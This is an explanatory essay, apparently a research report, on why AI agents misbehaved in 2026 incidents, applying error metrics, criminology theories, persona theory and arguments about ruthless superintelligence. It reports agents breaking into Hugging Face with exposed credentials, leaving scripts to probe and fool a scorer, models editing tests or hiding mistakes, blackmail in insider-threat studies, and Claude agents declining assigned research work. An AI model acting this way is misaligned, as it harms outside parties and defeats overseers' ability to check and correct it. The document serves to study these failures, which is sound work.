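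Investigators can also misread a candid record, especially when they need an AI model to read it. Wijk and colleagues' AI reader did not point out that the submission labelled "isolated diagnostics" was deceptive. A second AI reader then suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound *too* worrying, because other agents had approved it.

Anthropic understandably still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But the replays seem more informative about motive, because they show which facts change the behaviour without relying on the model to explain itself honestly.

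### Accidents or plots

If agents are mostly careless, their failures ought to be erratic. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) turns this into a measurement. Its researchers gave a model the same task many times and split its errors into two parts. *Bias* is the consistent part, such as choosing the same wrong answer every time. *Variance* is the scatter, such as choosing a different answer on each attempt. For a numerical answer:

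Error = Bias² + Variance

Incoherence = Variance ÷ Error

Here the error is the average squared distance from the right answer. An incoherence of 0 means all the error is consistent, and 1 means all of it is scatter.

Suppose two agents file expense claims that should come to £100. Agent A's claims are split equally between £104 and £106, and Agent B's between £96 and £106. Each agent is off by £4 half the time and £6 the other half, so both have an average squared error of (16 + 36) ÷ 2 = 26.

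| | Average claim | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | £105 | 25 | 1 | 26 | 4% |
| Agent B | £101 | 1 | 25 | 26 | 96% |

Across 1,000 claims, A overcharges by about £5,000 and B by about £1,000, because most of B's mistakes cancel out. An auditor would suspect A of fraud and B of carelessness. But many harms don't cancel out. For example, an agent that deletes a customer's records can't make up for it by being unusually careful later.

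*The Hot Mess of AI* predicts that failures dominated by bias will look like misalignment, and those dominated by variance will look like industrial accidents. The idea goes back to a 2023 survey by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. He had one group of people rank animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another rank them by how well their behaviour fitted a single consistent set of goals. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, hence the "hot mess". The survey was small and measured only people's impressions. Famous people may also seem less coherent than beetles because we know far more about their contradictions, and a complicated set of goals can look like no goal at all.

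The 2026 paper used measurements rather than impressions, on tasks ranging from multiple-choice questions to programming. The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became, even after the researchers allowed for task difficulty. The effect of model size varied, though larger models were more incoherent in several experiments. In a simplified setting, where the researchers trained models to imitate a procedure that moves steadily toward a goal, variance made up a larger share of the error in larger models.

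These results are less comforting than they sound, because incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. If a new model cuts squared bias from 60 to 5 and variance from 40 to 15, its total error falls from 100 to 20, but its incoherence rises from 40% to 75% because bias fell faster than variance. Incoherence could also rise because a model has become more erratic while remaining just as biased. Anyone worried about plots therefore needs to know the amount of bias as well as its share of the error.

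Bias on an exam question isn't a goal, either. A model that always gives the same wrong date for a battle just has a misconception. The measure can also miss a real goal. An agent that misbehaved only when it thought nobody was watching would look erratic to researchers who hadn't noticed what triggered the misbehavior.

The incidents of 2026 fit the accident prediction poorly. Nearly all the agents already active on the message board joined the attack, all four Opus 4.7 runs attacked the same company, and Anthropic's internal model rarely backed off when replayed. These results don't measure incoherence, because the agents on the board influenced one another and the replays all started from the same point. Even so, failures this repeatable look more like bias than random variation. The agents consistently put the test ahead of everything else, though that is very different from conspiring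 against anyone.

### Planning and persistence

An agent's incoherence is more reassuring about harms that require a long plan than about harms that require only one success in many attempts. If a plan has 20 steps, each with a 90% chance of working, and one failure ruins it, it works about 12% of the time. But if an agent needs only one success and can make 300 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance, it succeeds about 95% of the time.

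Erratic behaviour makes it harder for an agent to take lasting control of a company's systems, or to weaken several safeguards over months so that they fail together, because the agent would have to keep the same aim throughout and avoid giving itself away. It is less of an obstacle to stealing credentials, publishing malicious software or breaking into a badly protected server. These acts can still involve persistence. Mythos 5's search for a usable email address, for example, took hundreds of actions. OpenAI traces similar persistence back to May 8, when an agent with a spreadsheet task couldn't open the files it needed and tried to break out through the internal software store.

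Most real projects are a mixture, and the important factor is whether the agent can retry a failed step. The Hugging Face agents could keep attacking the company's servers until something worked, even though many had only a vague hope of finding something useful there. Fooling the scorer was harder, because submitting an answer ended an agent's run before it could see the result. The agents partly got around this by leaving scripts that would report back to the message board when the scorer ran. One script revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer, and later agents used this to design better scripts. By July 13 they still hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer, but the message board let them keep trying as a group, even though each agent could submit only once.

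## Do theories of human crime explain what AI agents do?

An agent's motive only partly explains what it does. Criminologists also study the circumstances in which people break rules. Until recently, though, they mostly treated AI as a tool for their own research or for human offenders. In *A Criminology of Machines* (2025), Gian Maria Campedelli of Italy's Bruno Kessler Foundation asked criminologists to study AI agents as actors in their own right, especially when they interact with one another.

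Campedelli distinguishes three kinds of behaviour. *Deviant* behaviour departs from what people expect of a system, even if it breaks no formal rule. *Unlawful* behaviour breaks a law, contract or regulation, and *criminal* behaviour is the narrower set of acts that criminal law forbids. OpenAI's agents were already deviant in May, when they began leaving one another notes in the software store. Two months later they broke into Hugging Face, which is the kind of act that criminal law covers. Campedelli points out that deviance can be a warning of worse to come, as it was in this case.

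He expected AI agents to affect online crimes such as fraud and hacking first, because these don't require a body, and the incidents of 2026 support that prediction. He was much less confident that theories of human crime would explain what agents do. Agents may lack guilt and empathy, and they may copy one another far faster than people can. Developers also increasingly train models on text written by other models, which could gradually make their behaviour less human.

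### Eighteen incidents and eleven families of theory

Lemieux and Abouzeid compared 18 incidents from 2026 with 11 families of theory, mostly from criminology, and rated how well the theories matched. A rating of *fit* means a first-hand source directly documents what the theory predicts. *Partial* means the researchers had to infer it, or it appears only in controlled experiments. *Breakdown* means the theory needs an assumption that the incidents contradict.

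| Theory | Why people break rules, according to the theory | Verdict for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Routine activity | A likely offender finds a suitable target with no capable guardian | Fit |
| Differential opportunity | People have access to illegitimate means | Fit |
| Organisational deviance and accidents | Institutions make decisions that each seem reasonable but add up to a disaster | Fit in structure |
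| Merton's strain theory | People want something they can't get legitimately | Partial |
| Rational choice | Offenders weigh what they might gain against what it might cost them | Partial, since the agent bears no cost |
| General strain theory | Bad treatment makes people angry or frustrated | Does not transfer |
| Social bonds | People with weak ties to others have little to lose | Breaks down, except for belief in the rules |
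| Self-control | Impulsive people want quick and easy rewards | Does not transfer |

A theory can fit the incidents well without being true of AI agents. Lemieux and Abouzeid call their comparisons plausibility probes, which are preliminary checks of whether a theory is worth testing properly. Suppose a researcher visited only burgled houses and learned that nearly all had been empty at the time. She couldn't say that empty houses attract burglars without knowing how many empty houses the burglars had left alone. Similarly, an agent crossed a limit in all 18 incidents, and there are no matching cases where the safeguards were just as weak but the agents behaved well. So the study can't establish what caused the behaviour or how often it happens.

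### Opportunity

Routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published in 1979, assumes that there will be likely offenders and explains crime by when they come across suitable targets without a capable guardian. A bicycle thief, for example, needs a bicycle worth stealing and a moment when nobody is watching it. Later versions add two more people who can prevent a crime: a *handler*, such as a parent, who controls the offender, and a *place manager*, such as a bar owner, who controls the setting.

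All these protections failed at Hugging Face. The unmonitored agents had no handler, the software store was a poorly managed place that let them reach the internet, and Hugging Face's security software was a guardian but not a capable one. The exposed credentials were also an ideal target because they were valuable and easy to find and take. In AISI's tests, the handler was deliberately weak, and human guardians prevented the harm.

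Criminologists also study what prompts a person to act on an opportunity. One hesitating agent went ahead after another posted "GO authorization arrived!", which Lemieux and Abouzeid compare to peer pressure. They also find something like *displacement*, in which offenders move elsewhere when their usual route is blocked. For example, the agents' message board came back four days after OpenAI wiped it.

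Routine activity theory transfers well to AI agents because it includes almost no account of the offender's mind. It would describe a fox in a henhouse about equally well, so its success gives no reason to think that AI agents resemble criminals in any deeper way. Its practical advice about isolating the agents and protecting the targets does carry over.

Opportunity also can't explain why some models cheat and others don't. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave agents 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests. One test contradicted the specification, so no correct program could pass all five. In one task, a function for recognising palindromes had to ignore punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". An attempt counted as cheating if the agent edited the tests or changed its program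 to pass the faulty one. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its 120 attempts, and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all 120. The models had the same opportunity, so the difference must lie in the models themselves, a kind of difference that routine activity theory leaves out by design.

In half the attempts, the instructions included a note that a human auditor would review every file change. Cheating fell somewhat, but not by enough to pass the preregistered statistical test. The effect varied a lot between models. Kimi K3, which the researchers added later, cheated in 57 of 60 attempts without the note and 26 of 60 with it. The DeepSeek and Qwen models cheated about as often either way. Among Qwen's cheating attempts, the share in which it considered being caught rose from 17% without the note to 62% with it, so it had noticed the warning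 and cheated anyway. A note is a weak guardian by the theory's standard, because it can't stop anyone.

### Blocked goals

In 1938 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that people turn to deviance when society teaches them to want something but blocks the approved ways of getting it. A person who wants to be rich and can't find a decent job might sell drugs. Merton used the term *innovation* for keeping the goal but replacing the approved means. Richard Cloward and Lloyd Ohlin added in 1960 that people also need access to illegitimate means, such as a supplier if they want to sell drugs.

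Several incidents follow this pattern closely. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved, and 93% of the discussion on the agents' message board was about those 198. The agents that probed public data providers had first made ordinary requests, which failed. Illegitimate means, such as exposed credentials or a poorly protected server, were available each time, which is why Cloward and Ohlin's addition gets the higher rating.

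Lemieux and Abouzeid rate Merton's own theory as only a partial explanation. A task that no model has solved may still be possible, so they can't be sure that the legitimate route was blocked. Some of AISI's agents also crossed the limits even when their instructions were correct, so a blocked route can't be the whole explanation.

Merton also described *ritualism*, another response to a blocked goal. People go through the motions without pursuing the goal, like a clerk who fills in every form but no longer cares whether anyone gets help. Something similar happened in an Anthropic experiment. One Claude agent declined to invent new ways for models to misbehave, and later agents that shared its notebook also declined. The usual measures of their work looked normal, and people took three days to notice. Lemieux and Abouzeid use "ritualism" only as a description here, because they can't tell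 which goals the agents had accepted.

If Merton's theory applies to AI agents, more pressure to reach a blocked goal should produce more cheating. Ozer and Nti tested this by telling some agents that they had failed repeatedly and others that they faced shutdown. Pressure raised the odds of cheating by about 76%, but after the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses at once, the effect could easily have been chance. An unplanned later comparison suggested that the two kinds of pressure worked differently. Among the three original models that cheated, repeated failure and criticism raised the rate from 68% to 86%, while the rate under threat of shutdown was 67%. Agents that fear for their survival would be expected to cheat more under that threat, but the researchers suspect that models recognise it as a test.

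### Emotion, self-control and social ties

Robert Agnew's general strain theory, from 1992, applies Merton's idea to individual psychology. Bad treatment causes anger or frustration, which lead to crime. The results on repeated criticism are what Agnew would predict, but they don't show that the agents were frustrated. Criticism also gives an agent information, since it implies that whoever set the task cares a great deal about passing the tests. Lemieux and Abouzeid conclude that the theory doesn't transfer, because it depends on emotions that nobody can establish these agents have.

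Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi's self-control theory, published in 1990, says that people who commit crimes tend to want immediate, easy rewards and to ignore the long-term consequences, and that this is a stable trait. But each of Anthropic's four incidents lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours, which doesn't look impulsive.

A long run isn't perfect evidence of patience. Opus 4.6 had tried to stop, and a compulsive gambler may also spend 30 hours at a table without any concern for the future. Mythos 5's search for a usable email address is better evidence, because the payoff was distant and the steps were tedious. Lemieux and Abouzeid don't think this refutes self-control theory, which wasn't meant to explain software. It suggests that people trying to predict trouble from AI agents should worry more about persistence than about impulsiveness.

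Ozer and Nti measured impatience more directly, using a questionnaire that psychologists give to people. It has 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. The standard model of such choices is:

V = A ÷ (1 + kD)

Here V is what an amount A is worth today if it arrives in D days, and k measures impatience. Someone who is equally happy with $11 today or $30 in a week has a k of about 0.25, because 30 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.25) ≈ 11. For someone who is equally happy with $54 today or $55 in 117 days, k is only about 0.00016.

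All seven models tested were patient to begin with, with typical values of k between 0.0003 and 0.006. A sentence about being under pressure raised k by a factor of 2.8 in a new conversation and by a factor of 12.6 after an earlier round of the same questions. The larger increase probably occurred because a model treats a repeated question as a request for a different answer. A stable trait shouldn't depend so much on where a sentence appears. The models also received no money, so they gave up nothing by choosing to wait.

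Hirschi had asked in 1969 why most people *don't* commit crimes. He answered that they have bonds to society: they care about other people, have careers to lose, spend their time on ordinary activities, and believe in the rules. An AI agent has no career to lose. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of AI agents doing audit work, argues that a junior auditor may give in to a superior for fear of the consequences, but an agent with nothing to gain or lose can only treat the superior's objection as information. This may be too simple, since training on human ratings can teach a model to tell people what they seem to want to hear.

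Lemieux and Abouzeid can apply only one of Hirschi's bonds, belief, to AI agents, and even that application is doubtful. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a shortcut in the 200 hypothetical dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave it. When they asked it to imagine having human impulses, it still refused every time and gave moral reasons in 88 of 100 answers. Despite these answers, it then cheated in most of the programming tasks.

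Theories of fraud have a similar difficulty with excuses. According to the *fraud triangle*, people commit fraud when they face pressure, see an opportunity, and can justify it to themselves. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the triangle for 35 simulated workplace scenarios but replaces justification with "reasoning", because some models acted harmfully without showing that they had understood the situation. An agent that hasn't noticed any wrongdoing has nothing to justify. In Ozer and Nti's tasks, however, the agents recognised the conflict between the test and the specification in 97% of the cheating attempts. Those agents were shown the contradiction directly, whereas the agents in *AM-Bench* had to discover the problem in emails and other workplace material.

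AI agents may still be useful for studying excuses. Gresham Sykes and David Matza proposed in 1957 that offenders excuse an act before committing it, and that the excuse makes the act possible. Criminologists normally hear people's excuses afterwards, so they have struggled to test this. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that agents write their reasoning before they act, so researchers can check whether agents that excuse an act are more likely to commit it.

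### The institution around the agent

Other theories place the fault in the institution. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and described how NASA had grown used to a known problem because earlier flights had survived it. She called this the *normalisation of deviance*. Accident researchers add that warnings often build up for a long time before anyone understands them, and that disasters tend to happen when several safeguards fail together.

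OpenAI's handling of its agents fits much of this. Warning signs had built up for seven weeks before the outage in July, and OpenAI resumed its tests after only a partial fix. Anthropic's pre-release audits also failed to flag the behaviour that later caused its incidents. But Lemieux and Abouzeid can't show that either company had normalised deviance in Vaughan's sense, because that requires a history of people repeatedly accepting the same warning.

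*The AI-Fraud Diamond* (2025) moves the "pressure" of the fraud triangle from the machine to the company. It mainly covers firms that deliberately set up AI systems to deceive people so that the firms can meet their targets. Nothing in the incidents of 2026 suggests that the developers wanted their agents to attack outsiders, but a company in a hurry can neglect its safeguards without wanting any harm.

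These theories transfer easily because they are still about people. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic decided what to monitor and when to resume testing, so the theories don't depend on AI agents resembling humans. The remedies are also familiar. For example, OpenAI now requires its responders to pause any activity they can't clear within 30 minutes.

### Rival explanations

Much of this behaviour can also be explained more simply as reward hacking. While training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found instances of the model writing instructions to their future selves to hide mistakes. One proposed inventing historical data and being "transparent only if asked". OpenAI suspects that deceptive answers had earned higher rewards. Lemieux and Abouzeid concede that reward hacking explains this case and the Hugging Face attack at least as well as strain theory does. They think strain theory is still useful because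 it can help developers look for a legitimate route that was blocked, as well as a faulty reward.

Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by giving agents solvable and unsolvable tasks under identical safeguards. If blocked goals drive the behaviour, agents should mostly stay honest when honest methods work. If training has taught them to take whatever route scores best, they should cheat on solvable tasks too whenever cheating is easier. Researchers could also keep the task the same and change the training, as Anthropic did in its simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack. Only the model it had trained to reward hack joined in. That result favours reward hacking but doesn't rule out strain, since a blocked goal might still trigger a habit learned in training.

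The other main rival explanation is faulty set-up. In Anthropic's and AISI's tests, agents had misleading or incomplete instructions, which may account for some of the misbehaviour. Ozer and Nti's results support this explanation. They added a short instruction saying that the specification took priority over any contradictory test, and that reporting the conflict was acceptable. Cheating stopped in all 280 attempts. Without the instruction, the five models that cheated had done so 88% of the time in matching conditions.

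However, the new instruction both told the agents which rule came first and gave them an honest way to finish the job. Merton would expect the second change to help as well, and Ozer and Nti read the result as support for his theory. Finding out which change mattered would require testing each one separately. Unclear instructions also don't explain why the agents kept quiet. An employee with contradictory orders might reasonably follow either one, but would normally mention the problem. The agents clearly explained it in only 30% of the attempts in which they cheated.

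Larger experiments can vary the circumstances while keeping the facts of the task fixed. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,532 pairs of tasks, each with a neutral version and one that adds pressure, a reward, an opportunity to escape checks, or a conflict between goals. Deception became more common in all nine models tested. In long-running tasks the rate rose by 56 percentage points on average, and Grok 4.5 went from 3% to nearly 100%. Circumstances therefore matter a great deal, which the 18 incidents alone couldn't establish. But these figures combine all four kinds of circumstance, so they aren't evidence for one theory over another. Some versions also include instructions to do something close to dishonest. In one example, a department requires the agent to preserve its original conclusion without reopening the review, and an agent that deceives people there may partly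 be doing as it was told.

Campedelli was particularly interested in whether agents learn bad behaviour from each other, as people do in Edwin Sutherland's theory of *differential association*. Sutherland held that people learn from those close to them both the techniques of crime and the attitudes that excuse it. The agents on the message board passed on techniques, including stolen credentials and methods for faking transcripts. It is much less clear that they passed on attitudes, because most were instances of the same model and might have reached the same decision separately. Lemieux and Abouzeid suggest checking the order in which agents saw each message and running the same tests without a shared channel. If isolated agents attacked just as often, their shared weights would explain the attacks better than learning from each other would.

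## Do AI systems misbehave for human-like reasons?

If shared weights explain why so many agents made the same choice, we also need to know how training produced that tendency. Several researchers at Anthropic think that language models learn human characters from human writing, and that a misbehaving model is acting out a bad one. If so, what we know about criminals and disloyal employees should help us predict what AI agents will do. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts much of this for today's models, but he expects far more capable AI to pursue its goals without the social instincts that restrain most people. If he is right, sociopaths will be the closest human comparison, and what we know about other wrongdoers will become less useful as AI improves.

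### Characters learned from text

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how a model could acquire a character. In pretraining, developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. Suppose one document is a story about a man whose former colleague asks him to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to represent what each of them wants and believes. It therefore learns to produce many *personas*, including those of real people, fictional characters and robots. Later training refines one of these personas, the helpful Assistant that users talk to.

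On this theory, training a model to give a certain response makes the Assistant more like the kind of character who would give it. Researchers who trained a model to use archaic names for birds found that it also said the United States had 38 states, the number in the late 19th century. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to be Pangolin, the model responded in German, though they had given it no examples of this in training.

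The theory also explains some odd mistakes. Claude has referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. Developers have no obvious reason to train models to say these things. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a short summary of the theory, claims that human-like behaviour is the default and that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant without it.

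But some of the personas are not human. Researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a few words about hiding a secret goal and let the model finish the sentence. It filled in making paperclips, a standard example in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training had rewarded this goal. The model was probably copying what people have written about AI, so its "motive" came from a thought experiment rather than from anything that drives human criminals.

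### How one bad habit spreads

The main evidence for the theory is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in unrelated ways. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by training a model to answer simple programming requests with insecure code. The model then began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues think the training made the Assistant more malicious in general, because a person who plants security holes in other people's code is probably malicious.

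A control experiment supports this. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. Other researchers have developed this into a technique called *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, so that writing it indicates obedience rather than malice.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) looks for the bad character inside the model. A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes as it processes text, and some patterns in them correspond to traits. The researchers found that bad training in four unrelated domains relied on one small set of patterns, which existed before the bad training began. They then changed these patterns to see what happened:

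| Intervention | Rate of broad misalignment |
|---|---|
| Bad training alone | 27.7% |
| Bad training, with the patterns removed from the activations throughout | 0.0% |
| Bad training, with the patterns removed only from the updates to the weights | 26.6% |
| No bad training, with the patterns added to the activations | Up to 45.4% |

The rates depend strongly on which questions the researchers ask, but the contrast is hard to explain unless these patterns help cause the misalignment. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains also made the misalignment worse. That makes sense if the model is inferring a character, because someone who behaves badly in several areas of life is more likely to be a bad person than someone who does so in only one.

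In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that might have produced similar patterns in four models. The patterns that caused misalignment matched stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Strengthening a single pattern could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and weakening one could bring a misaligned model almost back to normal.

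This suggests that an emergently misaligned model resembles a fictional villain more than a typical criminal, since most fraudsters don't plan to take over the world. Predictions based on crime statistics could therefore be wrong even if the persona theory is correct.

Vetter and colleagues also found that training models on the villain stories themselves did not reliably make the models misaligned, but training them on artificial question-and-answer pairs based on the same material did. The theory can probably explain this, since a model can learn a lot about the Assistant from a conversation in which the Assistant behaves like a villain, but nothing about it from a story about a villain. Still, the result means we can't simply blame the bad behaviour on models having read too much dark fiction.

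Other results fit less well with the idea of a single bad character. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained one model separately on six kinds of bad data, including insecure code, bad medical advice and risky financial advice. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned. Others gave harmful answers while identifying as aligned AI systems, so a developer can't rely on asking a model whether it is misaligned. People can be hypocrites too, but a hypocrite normally knows what he is hiding, and the study doesn't show that these models did.

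*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that bad training can also damage a model's ability to keep different characters distinct. A model that always acts like a villain may have been trained to favor that role, or it may have lost the ability to play others. If such a loss is common, some apparent malice is closer to a loss of skill, and the model's motives would be less human-like than its language suggests.

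Reward hacking may spread in a similar way. According to *Anthropic (2026) The Persona Selection Model*, persona-garden-patch's notes on the theory, training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to express impulses toward sabotage and world domination. This is stronger evidence for the persona theory than the behaviour of the reward-hacking Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, because an agent that only seeks high scores has a reason to attack a company that might hold clues about the scorer but gains nothing by talking about world domination.

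### Blackmail as ordinary bargaining

Some researchers trace AI misconduct to human writing but don't think the misconduct reveals a bad character. Their main example is Anthropic's 2025 study of insider threats, in which many models resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage, some after acknowledging that it was unethical.

*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) argues that blackmail is an extreme form of ordinary bargaining. It draws on the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory that human relationships follow four basic patterns: sharing within a group, ranking by authority, taking equal turns, and trading at a price. Blackmail combines the coercion found in some hierarchies with a market exchange in which the blackmailer sells silence. Human writing contains many milder cases, such as unequal treaties and take-it-or-leave-it contracts. A model trained on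 this writing will usually cooperate, as most people do, but it may turn to coercion when it has leverage over someone and few other options.

On this view, further training can make coercion less likely in familiar situations but can't remove the model's knowledge of how coercion works. Developers should therefore give more attention to the situations they put agents in. DecepEval fits this view, since it found that changing an agent's circumstances can greatly increase deception.

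However, Sornette and colleagues' theory is hard to test. Human writing also contains many people who refuse to blackmail anyone, so the theory could have explained a refusal just as easily. It would be more useful if it predicted, before an experiment, which circumstances lead to coercion. The experiments on emergent misalignment are more informative because they keep the code the same, change what it implies about its author, and get a different result.

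### The argument for a ruthless superintelligence

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes makes a prediction about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. He expects it to lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves its goals, and to be indifferent to whether anyone lives or dies. His argument runs:

1. An AI that could run innovative companies for years, or invent new fields of science, couldn't do so by choosing actions at random. Something must explain how it finds the right ones.
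2. Only two explanations work in practice. The AI either imitates what skilled people would do or searches for actions that bring about the outcomes it wants.
3. Imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people have already done.
4. A superintelligence must therefore get its abilities mainly from search.
5. Search is ruthless unless its designers find a way to prevent that, and nobody yet knows how.

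An AI that works by search in this way is a *consequentialist agent*. Byrnes mainly has in mind systems that combine *reinforcement learning* (training by trial, error and reward) with a model of the world used for planning. Such a system looks for whatever maximises its objective, so even an objective that sounds harmless can lead to harmful behaviour. "It's good if the human is happy" could lead it to drug the human by force, and "it's bad to lie" could become "it's bad to get caught lying".

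Byrnes predicts ruthlessness in future AI systems, not in current language models. He thinks current models get nearly all their abilities from pretraining, which is a form of imitation, and most of the people they imitate are not ruthless. If language models stay imitators, he thinks someone will eventually build superintelligence another way, and he expects that system to be ruthless. He expects the same of language models if someone finds a way to give them the full power of search.

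People also search for ways to get what they want, and together they invented everything from writing to modern industry without all becoming ruthless. Byrnes agrees, and attributes this to the social instincts that evolution gave them. He thinks there is probably a workable way to build non-ruthless AI of this kind, and he is trying to find one.

### Approval Reward

Byrnes calls the most important of these instincts *Approval Reward*. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he describes the brain as a reinforcement learning system that rewards eating when hungry and punishes pain. He thinks it also rewards us when someone we are dealing with feels good, and punishes us when that person feels bad, so we come to want others to like what we do. The effect spreads to cases where we only *imagine* what they would think, so people can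 take pride in following a rule when nobody is watching.

Ordinary rewards wouldn't produce this in a robot. Suppose its owner secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices it following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to be *noticed* following the rules, which isn't the same as caring about them. The human reward, by contrast, can respond to a person's own thoughts and plans, so someone planning to betray a friend can feel ashamed before doing anything the friend could notice.

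Approval Reward would also affect which goals an agent wants to keep. A person can want sweets and wish he didn't, and most people accept that their values will change over the years. Byrnes thinks this is because we mostly endorse the desires that our friends and heroes would admire. A consequentialist agent without Approval Reward would judge a desire by its results. If its goal was to cure cancer, it would want to keep that goal until it succeeded, because it might stop working on the cure if its goal changed.

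The instinct also helps people make long-term plans. Someone saving for a car gives up money now, but also feels proud now and can tell friends about their progress. According to Byrnes, people may suspect that someone who carries out a long plan without this kind of immediate social reward is a Machiavellian sociopath. This is why he thinks the sociopath is the closest human comparison. A sociopath may lack Approval Reward, but can still plan, understand what others feel, and act charming when it helps.

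The comparison has limits. A human sociopath still gets hungry and tired, and usually wants things other people can recognise, such as money or status, while an AI agent could have a goal that nobody would think to look for. Approval Reward is a hypothesis, and Byrnes concedes that nobody has worked out all the details of how it operates in people. If he has misunderstood how the brain produces kindness, he could also be wrong about what an AI would need to be kind.

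### Can imitation go further?

Several commenters on Byrnes's argument questioned whether imitation is as limited as he claims. Humans can invent things, so a sufficiently good imitation of a human should be able to as well. It might also copy the restraint humans show when they invent things.

Byrnes replies that a model can imitate a student before and after a month of studying mathematics but can't imitate the *process* of learning well enough to apply it to an entirely new field. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To match human progress, they would have to keep inventing new fields and building on them. He thinks they couldn't store all this knowledge as notes, because models struggle with large amounts of complicated material unlike anything in their training. They would have to keep updating their weights, and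 they would need a standard for telling good ideas from bad ones, or their mistakes would accumulate. He argues that any such standard would become a goal to maximise and would in time outweigh what the models had learned from people.

Byrnes based this claim on the models of early 2026, and it concerns a very demanding test. An AI could be extremely powerful without passing the sealed-world test, because real AI systems can run experiments and ask people for help. The argument is therefore weaker as a prediction about the next few generations of AI than as one about a civilisation of machines left to itself.

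One commenter thought developers could preserve a model's good character by continuing to train for it. Suppose a model starts with 100 units of training from human sources and adds 100 units a year from its own experience. After nine years, human sources make up 10% of its training. But if developers devote a fifth of each year's training to good character, the share that supports good behaviour never falls below 20%. The commenter gave this approach a better than 50% chance of working, but was less confident about superintelligence.

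However, the share of training spent on something doesn't determine how much it influences the model. If character training rewards only what overseers can see, it has the same flaw as the robot's reward button. Byrnes's argument is strongest here, because in the 2026 incidents agents tampered with the evidence they expected a scorer to check. But character training won't necessarily fail, because a model that already has a fairly good character might interpret new experiences in light of its values, as people often do, and so strengthen those values.

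Another commenter argued that honesty can be the better strategy even for a selfish agent. People who pretend to care about their friends, but exploit them whenever possible, tend to get found out, and keeping up the pretence takes effort. Overseers can inspect an AI far more closely than people can inspect one another, by examining its internal activations and rerunning the same situation many times. If they reward trustworthiness consistently, training might produce an AI that really is trustworthy, much as evolution produced people who care about their friends.

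Byrnes doubts that pretence takes much mental effort, because we easily switch between discussing a television character and the actor who plays her. He also argues that a ruthless agent can copy any honest behaviour that works, so honest agents gain no lasting advantage over it. If overseers detect scheming and train against it, they may only teach the AI to hide it better. His reply depends on an AI capable enough to know when honesty is useful and to keep pretending without making mistakes. Current agents are much easier to catch, so the case for selecting trustworthy ones seems stronger now than it would be with a superintelligence.

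### Would the agent seek power?

People who think a ruthless agent could do serious harm even with a modest goal usually cite *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means. Money, computing power and survival all help with almost any goal, so an agent might resist shutdown simply because it couldn't finish its task afterwards.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people often run three claims together:

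- *Goal realization*: some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The second claim doesn't follow from the first without further argument. Thorstad notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The third claim needs far more argument, since most people who want some power have no interest in ruling the world.

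This is a good objection to treating instrumental convergence as a proof. It is less effective against Byrnes, who expects a superintelligence to lack the scruples that stop Thorstad from robbing the bank. They disagree about whether advanced AI will have other values strong enough to limit its pursuit of any one goal.

Thorstad is fairly optimistic because he thinks that language models understand human instructions too well to make the crude mistakes of simple AI agents, which can learn bad goals. One such agent, which researchers had rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. When Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused for sensible moral reasons. GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence about behaviour, since GPT-5.6 Sol cheated despite its good answers to Ozer and Nti's dilemmas.

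He also disputes a mathematical argument for power-seeking that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They define the power of a situation as:

Power = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of (V − R)

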